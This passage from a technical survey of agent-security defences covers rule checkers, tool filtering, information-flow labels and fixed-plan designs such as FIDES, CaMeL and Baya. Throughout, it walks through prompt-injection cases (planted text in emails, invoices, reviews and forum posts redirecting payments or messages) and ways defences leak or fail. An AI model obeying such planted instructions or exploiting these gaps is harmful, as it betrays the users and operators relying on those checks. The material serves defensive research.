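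These agents do fixed kinds of tasks with tools made for them. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Most of those gave nothing at all, and some gave only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". The other 15% all concerned agents for a particular domain. The 74% figure is therefore good evidence about a refund agent or an airline agent, but very little evidence about a general assistant with a shell and a browser.

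### AgentSpec's triggers, predicates and enforcement

A checker can also do more than allow or refuse. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language in which each rule names an event, some conditions and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here an attempt to transfer money. A trigger can also be the end of the task or a change in the agent's surroundings, such as a self-driving car detecting a red light. The `check` line lists predicates, which are functions that return true or false. The exclamation mark means "not", so this rule applies when the recipient isn't a family member. If every predicate on the line holds, AgentSpec carries out the enforcement action, which here is to ask the user. Other enforcement actions stop the agent or run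 a predefined operation, such as increasing the car's following distance. Another has the model re-examine its own plan, so the rule depends on the model's judgement again.

AgentSpec lets an action proceed if no rule applies to it, whereas Progent has a fail-safe default and blocks it.

Rules in both languages are short, but AgentSpec's predicates can involve a lot of work. The transfer rule is meant to allow a payment to the user's son Bob but stop one to a new colleague also called Bob, so its predicate has to identify the recipient by more than a first name. Another rule prevents a household robot from pouring water onto a laptop. Its predicate is a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and the robot can't water anything its owner hasn't put on the list. In a test on code, a third rule flagged 24 scripts for unpacking stored data in a potentially unsafe way. Wang and colleagues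 inspected the scripts, found all 24 harmless and let them run.

### Removing tools before the task begins

Tool filtering requires no written conditions. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, a language model picks the tools needed for the user's request, and the software removes the rest. An agent asked to summarise some emails might keep only the tool for reading them. An injected instruction to send an email would then fail because the agent has no way to send one.

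Debenedetti and colleagues found this simple defence particularly effective on AgentDojo, where many user tasks only read data and the attacker's task usually has to change or send something. They say it fails when nobody can choose the tools in advance because the result of one call determines what the agent must do next. It also fails when the tools for the user's task are all the attacker needs, which is true of 17% of AgentDojo's security cases. For example, the payment tool an agent needs to pay a bill can also be used to pay a thief. If the user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an injection could also tell it to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

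A filter doesn't check a call's arguments, so it either removes a tool or permits every use of it. Progent's rules also check arguments, so they can permit messages to one person and block messages to everyone else, but whoever writes such a rule has to know who that person is.

### What the author has to foresee

Xiang and colleagues use a task from AgentDojo to show how hard that can be. A user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the necessary channels, using the details in a message from Bob in Alice's inbox. Under least privilege, the agent could read only that inbox, invite only the person Bob names, and add her only to the channels he lists. At the start of the task, an author could write the rule about the inbox but not the other two, because the name and the channels are in a message that nobody has opened yet.

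If the rule leaves the name open, the agent can invite anyone, including an outsider whom an attacker has recommended in another message in the same inbox. If the rule allows no invitations until someone supplies a name, the agent can't finish the task. The checker could take the name from the inbox during the task, but it would also need a rule about where data came from, because a name alone doesn't show whether Bob or an attacker wrote it.

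Whoever writes the rules also has to know what each tool does. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file`, which is described as writing text to a file. Its code also sends the length of that text to a service that collects usage statistics. If a company wants to allow local file writes and forbid network traffic, but its rules rely on the names and descriptions of tools, they will let this tool send data over the network. The developers of Claude Code made the same mistake with the `ping` command.

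Brooker notes in a footnote that his box depends on tools that nobody can trick into unexpected side effects. He thinks cloud services mostly meet this condition because their developers already assume hostile clients. That is less reassuring for the thousands of small tool servers that Adam and colleagues have in mind, some with code that users can't inspect. Where the code is available, Adam and colleagues would have a program analyse it and list the tool's effects. The analysis can show that `write_file` writes to disk, but not which file, because the path isn't known until the tool is called. They would therefore also have the tool check the path each time it runs.

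Even if the person writing the rules understands every tool, permitted calls can cause harm in combination. In another example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, which is now public even though no attacker was involved. Adam and colleagues observed Claude 4.5 Haiku make this mistake. A checker that recorded the first step could have blocked the second, but only if someone had specified that the file contained a key.

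Some attacks don't need a forbidden tool call. If a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, a seller can plant text that makes the agent prefer the seller's own kettle, and the purchase is still one the user authorised. Shi, He and colleagues say that Progent cannot prevent attacks of this kind, or attacks that only change what the agent writes to the user.

### Rules about meaning and checks on commands

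People usually state what they want in terms that a checker doesn't have. "Do not share sensitive data" is about what the data means, while the checker receives a command, a file path or a web address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap and attributes it to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies each website receives. The operating system couldn't enforce the cookie rule, because it handles files and network connections and has no information about which website a cookie belongs to. An agent turns a request such as "send the client an update" directly into a command, with no layer in between that defines "client".

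In practice, policy writers replace the rule about what data means with one about where it is stored or sent. They might forbid reading a certain folder, or uploading to any site that isn't on a list. Such rules still let an agent include a sensitive figure in an email to a permitted address, and they stop it from sending a harmless report to an unlisted site.

When an agent has a shell, even a rule about places is hard to check, because the text of a command may not show what it does. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could detect file deletion by searching the agent's code for a command such as `rm`. But a Python program can delete a file without using `rm`, and the command that starts a script doesn't show what the script contains.

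*Tether*, a November 2026 paper mainly from Google and Google DeepMind, describes a checker that finds out what a command does by running it in isolation. In the paper's example, a company wants to keep its list of servers private, and the agent proposes three commands:

1. Upload `report.txt`, a harmless status report, to GitHub.
2. Copy the server list over `report.txt`.
3. Upload `report.txt` to GitHub again.

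The first and third commands are identical, so a checker that looks only at the current command can't allow one and block the other. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the real files, so any changes are provisional. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. From these it infers simpler actions such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that site". It also labels each file by sensitivity, and a copy takes the original's label. After the second command, `report.txt` is labelled "sensitive". The policy allows uploads only of public files, so Tether blocks the third command. It would still block the upload if the list had first been copied through several temporary files, because each copy would take the same label.

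If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards them. Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata hold actions back in a similar way, and Tether has the same limit when a command sends a request that needs a reply. Tether has to judge the request by what the command has done so far, and can't take it back after forwarding it.

Tether can't always recover exactly what a program did with its data, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the two are unrelated. This makes missed leaks less likely but causes some false blocks, which affected between 2% and 5% of harmless runs in two coding tests.

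The guarantee also depends on the inference being right, so the software that interprets system calls becomes part of the trusted computing base. Tether's developers tested it by generating random sequences of file operations, carrying out each operation by one of many possible methods, and comparing the inferred actions with the true ones. Tether can't follow data inside a database or a background service, although it can block access to them. It also isn't designed to stop attacks that break no rule about data flows or privileges. Someone still has to specify that the server list is sensitive, because Tether can infer a command's effects but not which of them matter to the company.

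### Translating requirements into formal rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes to automate that connection. Software would translate requirements in ordinary language into a formal policy and verify the translation, and a reference monitor would then enforce the policy. Let *N* be the requirements in ordinary language and *P* the formal policy. The translation is correct if *N* and *P* agree on every authorisation decision. For every action *a* and every state *s* that the system can reach:

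*N* permits *a* in *s* ⟺ *P* permits *a* in *s*

If *P* permits something that *N* forbids, the policy leaves a security hole, and if *P* forbids something that *N* permits, it causes a false block.

Software can check this kind of agreement between two formal policies. Cedar comes with a program that turns policies into logical formulas. A solver then either proves that two policies permit exactly the same requests or produces a request on which they differ. The solver can't compare *N* with *P*, because *N* isn't a formula. Someone first has to decide what *N* permits, and where *N* is ambiguous there may be no single right answer. A language model can make that decision, but its answers are only probably right. A person can write a formal version of *N*, but checking whether that version matches *N* raises the same problem.

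Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, accept this and try to keep the human work small and easy to check. In their main example, a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download any track, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The system breaks such a text into short conditions and shows each one in plain English, next to the sentence it came from, to a reviewer who approves or rejects it. From the approved conditions, the system calculates which requests the policy must allow and the most it may allow. A language model then writes the policy. The solver tests it against these bounds, and the system returns any violation to the model for repair.

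The final check is exact, but only relative to what the reviewer approved. If the system represents "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, a member of any band could download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this mistake, because all later checks use the same vocabulary. The reviewer may also be another language model, which saves work but removes human judgement. The system's policy was equivalent to an independently prepared reference policy in 178 of 200 test cases and differed in 22. When the same model wrote the policy directly, it was equivalent in 132.

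Mondl and colleagues rely more on models. A program checks the generated Cedar rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a language model judges whether they match the original text. The researchers translated an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records and applied the generated rules to recordings of earlier runs. In one set of ordinary tasks, these rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Hong and colleagues had written guardrails by hand for 23 of the 88 rules, and none of the runs was unsafe under those 23 rules.

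Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to their translation covering more of the policy. They may be right, since the two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate who the patient was and get confirmation before writing. But an overly strict translation would also stop almost every write in ordinary work, as this one did. Recordings can't show which explanation is correct, because an agent in a recording can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

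*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the full criterion as unlikely to be met soon. It suggests agreeing on definitions first, such as which sites count as trusted, and restricting how people write the requirements and the policy, to make a probabilistic check more reliable. It also calls for translators that can revise *P* as the requirements change, with a known limit on how far *P* can depart from *N*.

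For an open-ended task, *N* may not contain the answer. The user who wanted a colleague added to "the necessary channels" did not say which ones. Before the agent reads Bob's message, even a perfect translation of the request can't determine whether the colleague belongs in a particular channel, but the checker has to allow or block the call to add her.

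## Rules that track where data came from

A checker could let the agent invite only the people Bob names if each name came with a record of who wrote it. Information-flow control keeps such records by attaching a label to every piece of data, showing where the data came from or who may see it. When a program combines data, it also combines their labels. When data reach a tool, a monitor compares the labels with the tool's policy. Tether does this for files, but an agent also needs labels on the text in the model's context.

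### Labels and checks

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read them. If a program derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is the "join" of the other two:

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The join of T and U is U, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

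Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for tool calls:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a trusted label on the decision to call the tool and on the arguments.
- A tool may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One email contains an instruction to forward the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. Once the model has read that instruction, its context is untrusted, and so is every tool call it generates. The first rule blocks both the forwarded email and the summary the user asked for. The second rule blocks the forwarded email because the attacker isn't one of that email's permitted readers, and allows the summary if the manager may read every email used to write it. The second rule can't stop an injection from making the agent send the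 manager a misleading summary.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires some tools that send data out to satisfy only one of the two rules. An agent that decides to disclose something before reading any untrusted text is presumably doing what the user wanted.

### Noninterference and the LLMbda calculus

Noninterference is the property that hidden inputs have no effect on visible outputs. For secrets, this means that rerunning the agent with only the secrets changed would produce the same public outputs. For integrity, changing only the untrusted inputs must leave the trusted outputs the same. The rule that an agent's emails must reveal nothing about salaries requires noninterference. A label tracker marks everything the salaries might have affected, including some things they didn't.

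A tracker can easily miss information that a program reveals by leaving data unchanged. Suppose a program starts with a public note saying that a customer is rich, and changes it to "not rich" only if the customer's secret balance is low. A simple tracker labels the note as secret when the program changes it. If the customer is rich, the program leaves the note alone, so the note stays public and the program can email it to anyone, revealing that the balance isn't low. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this kind of leak in the interpreter of CaMeL, another defence that labels data.

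Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such leaks. Its programs can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value and the conversation itself carry labels. Everything the program computes inside a branch that depends on a secret counts as secret, and the interpreter stops the program before it can add to a public conversation there.

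Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that generate and run their own code. They checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, and the theorems also cover the interpreter that calls the model. Because a model's answers are random, the main theorem compares probabilities. If two starting points differ only in data hidden from an observer, and every run finishes, then each result the observer can see has exactly the same probability from both.

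If some runs don't finish, the probabilities can differ by a limited amount. For example, if 2% of runs fail to finish whichever secret the agent holds, no visible result can be more than two percentage points more likely with one secret than with the other. A run counts as unfinished if the interpreter stops it for breaking a rule, so a refusal can reveal something about the secret. This matters if an attacker can cause many refusals. CaMeL's retry loop ran outside its label tracking, and Garby and colleagues describe how an attacker could use it to extract a whole secret, one bit per attempt.

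The theorem assumes that the sources are labelled correctly. If a developer marks a page of public comments as trusted, the interpreter will track the wrong label. Developers also have to put a check in every sensitive tool.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that uses these labels. It guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. FIDES tracks the data that go into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent emails the office only when someone's salary exceeds £100,000, the email reveals something about the salary even if its text is harmless. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would essentially mean banning publicly visible tool calls after the agent has read a secret.

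FIDES tries to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that plans the task. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Suppose the user wants a summary of their top three emails sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planning model calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted text as `#read_emails_0`.
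2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable. FIDES stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`, also untrusted.
3. The planning model calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and `#query_llm_0` as the message.

The decision to send the message and the choice of recipient are both trusted, so a policy can permit the call even though the message is untrusted. An attacker could make the summary empty or false, but couldn't change who receives it.

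The planning model did not need to read the emails in this task. It would need some information from them if the user asked it to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and a policy may accept that one bit as harmless enough. If the planning model needs the full text, it has to open the variable, which makes its context untrusted.

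Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. No attack that violated the policies succeeded. An ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with checks. On the Slack tasks, the ordinary agent fell from 93.3% to 20.0%, and FIDES reached 47.6%. Some of FIDES's failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, and o1, a stronger model, did better. But many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of those tasks by design.

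The labels in this test were better than most developers could expect. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but nobody has a list of the fields that future attacks will use.

### The bill and the flowers

Labels let a payment rule depend on where the recipient came from. Xiang and colleagues examine one such rule, which CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's payment tool. It allows a payment only if the user alone specified the recipient and the recipient is allowed to see all the payment details. This stops a planted instruction from sending money to a stranger's account.

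Now suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill from xyz@abc.com, and the account details are in the attached invoice. The rule blocks the payment because those details came from the email's sender. To avoid this false block, the rule's author would have had to foresee that users sometimes want a document to specify the recipient, and decide which documents may do so.

Suppose instead that the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought at a certain shop. The agent looks up the price online, where an attacker has planted text that makes a £30 bouquet appear to cost £300. The rule allows the agent to send Joe £300 because his name came from the user, he is allowed to see the payment details, and the rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. To prevent this, the rule's author would have had to foresee that the amount might come from a web page and that someone might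 want to change it. Requiring the amount to come from the user would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from looking up the real price.

A payment rule in *NOMOS* accepts a recipient only if the user has named them or the account has paid them before. In one AgentDojo attack, a prompt injection makes the agent try to send $0 to an unknown account with the user's private data in the subject line. The rule blocks this transfer without checking the subject line, but it would allow the same transfer to a previous payee.

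*Environment Steering* (2026) handles a new supplier's bill with a rule that the recipient's account number must appear in a bill the agent has fetched, and that the bill must not be an injection. The first condition needs only a simple comparison, but the second requires a judgement about the text. A bill with only its account number altered could satisfy both.

### Why labels accumulate

A conventional program's code shows which inputs each result depends on, but any part of a language model's context may affect any word of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, developers can only assume that the output carries the labels of all its inputs. If a tracker removed an input's label because the output looked unrelated to that input, an attacker could use the model to get untrusted text labelled as trusted. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data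 between requests, applies the same rule to a model without tools, so the model's output is no more trusted than its inputs.

For example, an agent might have to find out why a company's website crashes and then deploy a fix. In the trace below, the label lists everyone who may have contributed to the agent's context. Only the user and the company's programmers are trusted.

| Step | Label afterwards |
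|---|---|
| Read the user's request | user |
| Read the source code | user, programmers |
| Read the error log, which quotes visitors' requests | user, programmers, visitors |
| Search for the error message online | user, programmers, visitors, forum authors |
| Write a patch and save it | user, programmers, visitors, forum authors |
| Request deployment | user, programmers, visitors, forum authors |

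The context becomes untrusted at the third step and stays that way. If deployment requires a trusted label, the monitor blocks it, even if the patch only fixes a typo in the company's own code. The saved file has the same label as the context, so if another agent reads the file tomorrow, its context becomes untrusted too.

No ordinary step makes an agent's label less strict. *APPA* (2026) shows that, with a finite set of labels, the label can become stricter only a limited number of times. Clearing the labels at the end of a session would make the next session more useful, but would also let an attacker's text return from the agent's memory as trusted. *MemLineage* (2026) therefore stores a label with each memory entry and signs the entry cryptographically, so the signature no longer matches if someone changes the label.

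Splitting the work among several agents slows the accumulation, because each agent has its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how a "high-sensitivity" label spreads through groups of agents. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced or carried the label. In groups that had to pass messages through intermediaries, the gap between this share and that of the best possible layout grew as tasks lengthened from 4 to 20 tool calls.

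Labels spread less with more agents and more direct connections, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But direct connections have to be monitored, and their number grows quickly, from 10 among five fully connected agents to 190 among 20. Even in the best layout, some calls still carried the label. The simulation didn't use a language model or measure how many tasks would fail, so it shows how labels spread but not how much work agents would lose.

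### Making exceptions

The two standard exceptions are endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted, and declassification, which releases selected secret data. In the example above, a programmer could review and endorse the patch, and the monitor would then allow its deployment.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse data. In their example, an email lists ten items, each requiring a consequential tool call. Instead of approving all ten calls, the user can endorse the email once and let the agent make them without further approval. On AgentDojo, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many human interventions as Prudentia. They measured this on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would always agree. If an attacker had added an eleventh item and the user had missed it, endorsing the email would have authorised that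 item too.

Garby and colleagues tested the benefit and drawback of endorsement on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their agent writes its plan before reading untrusted data, and the plan can endorse data that the agent will read later. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. If the agent can't endorse the file, it blocks this attack but also can't complete the task when the file is genuine.

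Endorsement is safer when the data can take only a few values. If an agent sorts an email into one of eight categories, an attacker who controls the email can influence the choice by at most three bits, since log₂ 8 = 3. Three bits are too few to convey an account number, but even one bit can do harm if a "yes" makes the agent pay a false claim.

Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. If a user declassified a medical letter so that the agent could send it to an insurer, the label would no longer stop the agent from sending it to the user's employer. They preferred to have the user approve each disclosure separately. The LLMbda calculus does keep declassification separate from endorsement. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't leak secrets into public outputs, whatever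 untrusted inputs the attacker chooses.

### Finer labels and authenticated sources

Finer labels reduce the need for exceptions. Costa and colleagues label each field of an email or bank transaction separately, so an agent can read a payment's date and amount without taking on the label of its subject line. This works when the data have fields, but a paragraph on a web page usually has none.

Working out which inputs affected a model's output is harder. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. This can justify a less restrictive label but requires extra computation. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into each tool call. On an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes.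 *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. A policy that relies on these scores has to balance misses against false blocks, as Ray's judges do. Neither approach guarantees that every untrusted input leaves a label.

Authentication can also justify trusting more sources. Mail servers can use a standard called DMARC to check that an email came from the domain in its address, and software developers can sign their documentation or code. If the company at abc.com has authenticated its email, a payment rule could accept account details from that domain when the user asks to pay the company's bill. The rule would then allow payment of the real bill but block one from a lookalike address.

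This requires the sender to use authentication and the policy's author to decide what each sender may supply. It also can't protect a customer whose supplier has lost control of its mailbox, because a fraudulent invoice sent from that mailbox would pass the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore warns against automatically trusting data whose origin is known. For the agent repairing the website, the right fix may be in a stranger's forum post. A signature could prove who wrote the post, but the policy would still need a rule for an author nobody at the company had heard of when the task began.

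## Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted data

The agent repairing a website lost its trusted label when it read the error log, because the same model read the log and chose the next step. Developers can give these two jobs to different models. One model writes a fixed plan from the user's request before the agent opens any outside content, and another reads that content but can't change the plan.

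### Two models and an interpreter

Even a plain list of steps gives some protection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant whose user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before reading the calendar, the model commits to two calls, one to read today's entries and one to email John Doe, and leaves the body of the email blank. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't add a third call or change the recipient.

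In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed a stricter separation, the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, ordinary software stores the address in a variable. The privileged model can call an email tool with that variable without reading its contents.

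CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, has the privileged model write the whole task as a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the agent looks for Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. Slightly simplified, the program is:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Find Bob's email in: " + messages,
                           EmailAddress)
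send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The language is a restricted form of Python that leaves out, for instance, arbitrary `while` loops. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program one line at a time:

1. It calls the channel tool and stores the text in `messages`, with a provenance label.
2. It gives the text to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and nothing else.
3. It checks the messaging tool's policy against the labels and, if the policy allows the call, sends the message.

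FIDES also keeps untrusted text in variables, but its planning model chooses one tool call at a time and can read a variable's contents when it needs them. CaMeL's planner finishes writing the program before any of it runs.

The planner therefore has to know the format of every tool's output in advance. An ordinary agent can call a tool and work out the format from the result, but CaMeL's planner must write the code that parses the result before the tool runs. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of every tool's output in two benchmarks before CaMeL agents did reasonably well on them. They consider this a small job that developers do once for a given set of tools.

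### What control-flow integrity leaves open

This design provides control-flow integrity, which means untrusted content can't add actions to the authorised plan. As Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, every tool call must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tools' descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which of the program's branches runs, but can't create a new one. No post in the chat channel can make the agent delete a file, because the program has no line that deletes files.

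The guarantee assumes that the tool descriptions are safe for the planner to read, although third parties may have written them. *SPA* describes ACE, a system that removes this assumption from planning. Its planner invents abstract tools from the request alone, and a later stage matches them to the installed tools.

Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values in the plan. Someone can post in the channel that Bob's new address is eve@evil.com, and the agent will send Eve the message. Preventing this requires data-flow integrity, meaning untrusted content can't choose the branch or set security-critical arguments. CaMeL relies on its policies on labelled data for this. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would stop the message to Eve but, as with the honest bill, would also block Bob's real address.

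*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack outcome manipulation. The term also covers the misleading summary and the attack in which the seller changes which kettle an agent buys, since neither adds a call to the plan.

An attacker can manipulate the outcome more when the plan leaves more to the quarantined model. If the user wants the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200, the program can fetch the listings, discard those that cost $200 or more, sort the rest by rating and add the top one to the basket. No model reads the reviews, so an instruction in a review to ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair has no effect. If the user wants headphones that reviewers find comfortable, a model has to read the reviews, and text planted in them can influence its choice.

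A manipulated answer can also leak secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. An injection causes a leak if it lets the attacker learn something that no input would have revealed through the reference agent. In the two-model design, an injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answers, but a corrupted answer can reveal anything the program supplied with the question. For example, the program might supply an email and the user's whole calendar, and ask for a reply that proposes a time. An injected line in the email can make the model copy the calendar into the reply, which the program then sends to the attacker. Much less could leak if the program supplied only the user's free hours.

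Dongol also examines a simpler arrangement with no quarantine, in which the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. A computer-checked proof shows that this prevents additional leaks for any fixed plan, if each injection is a single call, the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and the attacker sees only the contents and order of the agent's messages. However, the agent can't complete a plan that requires it to send a reply after reading an email.

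### A retired endpoint and a failing test

Xiang and colleagues give an example of a fixed plan that fails with no attacker present. A user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The plan is to request the invoices from the address `/v1/invoices`, extract the amounts and draw a chart. But the service returns "410 Gone", a standard code for something that no longer exists, because the company has moved the data to `/v2/invoices/search`. The new address appears only in the documentation.

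A useful agent would look up the documentation, switch to the new endpoint and adjust the code that reads the response. But the fixed plan has no step for opening the documentation, and the planner has already finished. Rerunning the program produces the same error every time.

Developers could restart the planner and give it only the number 410, which is too short to contain a hidden instruction. The planner would know that the endpoint had gone, but not what had replaced it. To find out, it would have to read the documentation or get the new name from a quarantined model that had read it. Either way, outside text would determine where the agent sends its next request, and an attacker who could edit the documentation could supply a malicious address. The planner could have written a branch for this error at the start, but Xiang and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant errors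 in advance.

Their other example is a coding agent that has to run a project's tests and fix the failures. It always runs the tests, reads the failure log, changes the code and runs the tests again, but the changes it needs to make depend on the log. One failure may come from a loop that stops one item too early. Another may come from two processes that interfere with each other, and fixing it may require redesigning how they share data. Each change also affects what fails next, so the agent can't plan the third repair before making the second.

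A fixed program could repeat the outline a set number of times and have the quarantined model write each change from the log. This would preserve control-flow integrity, since the log couldn't add a tool call. But the program would control little beyond the outline. The next test run would execute whatever code the quarantined model had written, and that code could carry out an instruction planted in the log. The quarantined model also couldn't investigate by reading another file unless the program included a file-reading call and let that model choose the path.

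### Baya, a web agent that compiles its task

An agent that clicks and types on a website can't plan far ahead. The same click may open a product on one page and submit an order on another, and many buttons appear only after earlier clicks. Piet and colleagues argue that planners need an interface of named operations with known effects. They judge that no task in WebArena, a benchmark of chores on self-hosted websites, would need replanning if that interface were complete.

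In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such an interface by hand for four of WebArena's sites, along with an agent called Baya that plans with it. They began with the operations that each site already offered to programs. The discussion forum had only 16, enough for 33% of its tasks, and none for voting or replying. The researchers filled such gaps with small scripts that operate a browser. For each operation, they also recorded the arguments and result, what must be true beforehand, what the operation changes, and which errors it can return. The sites' own descriptions often lacked these details. For example, the shop's description marked product options as optional, although the shop requires a size and colour before adding clothing to a basket.

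Baya then handles each task in three stages:

1. **Compilation.** A coding agent receives the request, the catalogue of operations and notes on each site. It writes a Python program and tests it against made-up responses, in a sandbox with no network access.
2. **Execution.** A separate process, which has the login details, runs the program on the live site. The program may call a quarantined model to interpret text, but it seldom needs to. In 616 of 627 runs, no model received any content from the site.
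3. **Repair.** If the program fails, the coding agent receives an error report and may revise the program, up to three times.

Suppose a program adds an item to a wish list and leaves out the quantity, which the interface lists as optional. The live site rejects the request, an error report shows that the quantity is missing, and the coding agent adds it. The agent is replanning from very little information. Error reports can identify a missing field or a failed login, but they must not contain product names, reviews or anything else that users of the site wrote. The interface's developers must ensure this for every operation. If one operation copied a review into its error message, an injection could reach the planner, and Chow and colleagues exclude that case from their threat model.

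The evaluation compared Baya with two reactive agents, which choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. The utility test used three models on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, an audited revision of the WebArena benchmark. The security test used 84 attack cases from WASP, a set of injections planted on websites.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate | Time per task | Cost per task |
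|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s | $0.70 |
| Reactive, with browser and interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s | $0.34 |
| Reactive, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s | $0.16 |

One of the reactive agents also had access to the interface, so that access doesn't explain Baya's lead. Extra computation may explain part of it. Baya's planner worked inside commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and used about twice as many tokens as the reactive agent with the interface, which had to stop after 30 steps. The lead over the better reactive agent ranged from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the reactive agent with the interface beat Baya on both shopping sites, where one click on "Reorder" can replace half a dozen calls.

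An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans as structured lists of calls, which a fixed engine interpreted. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 66.9% across the four sites, compared with 82.4% for the version that writes Python. Some of the performance lost with fixed plans therefore comes from the language the planner has to use.

The attack success rates in the table count every case in which the agent took a step towards the attacker's goal. Attackers fully achieved that goal in only one of the twelve combinations of reactive agent, model and site, where they succeeded in 5.6% of cases. Baya's 0% is expected from its design for attacks that introduce new actions, but the test didn't cover outcome manipulation. Baya also completed fewer of the users' tasks in parts of this test. On the forum with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1%, compared with 91.7% for the reactive agent with the interface,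 which also resisted every attack.

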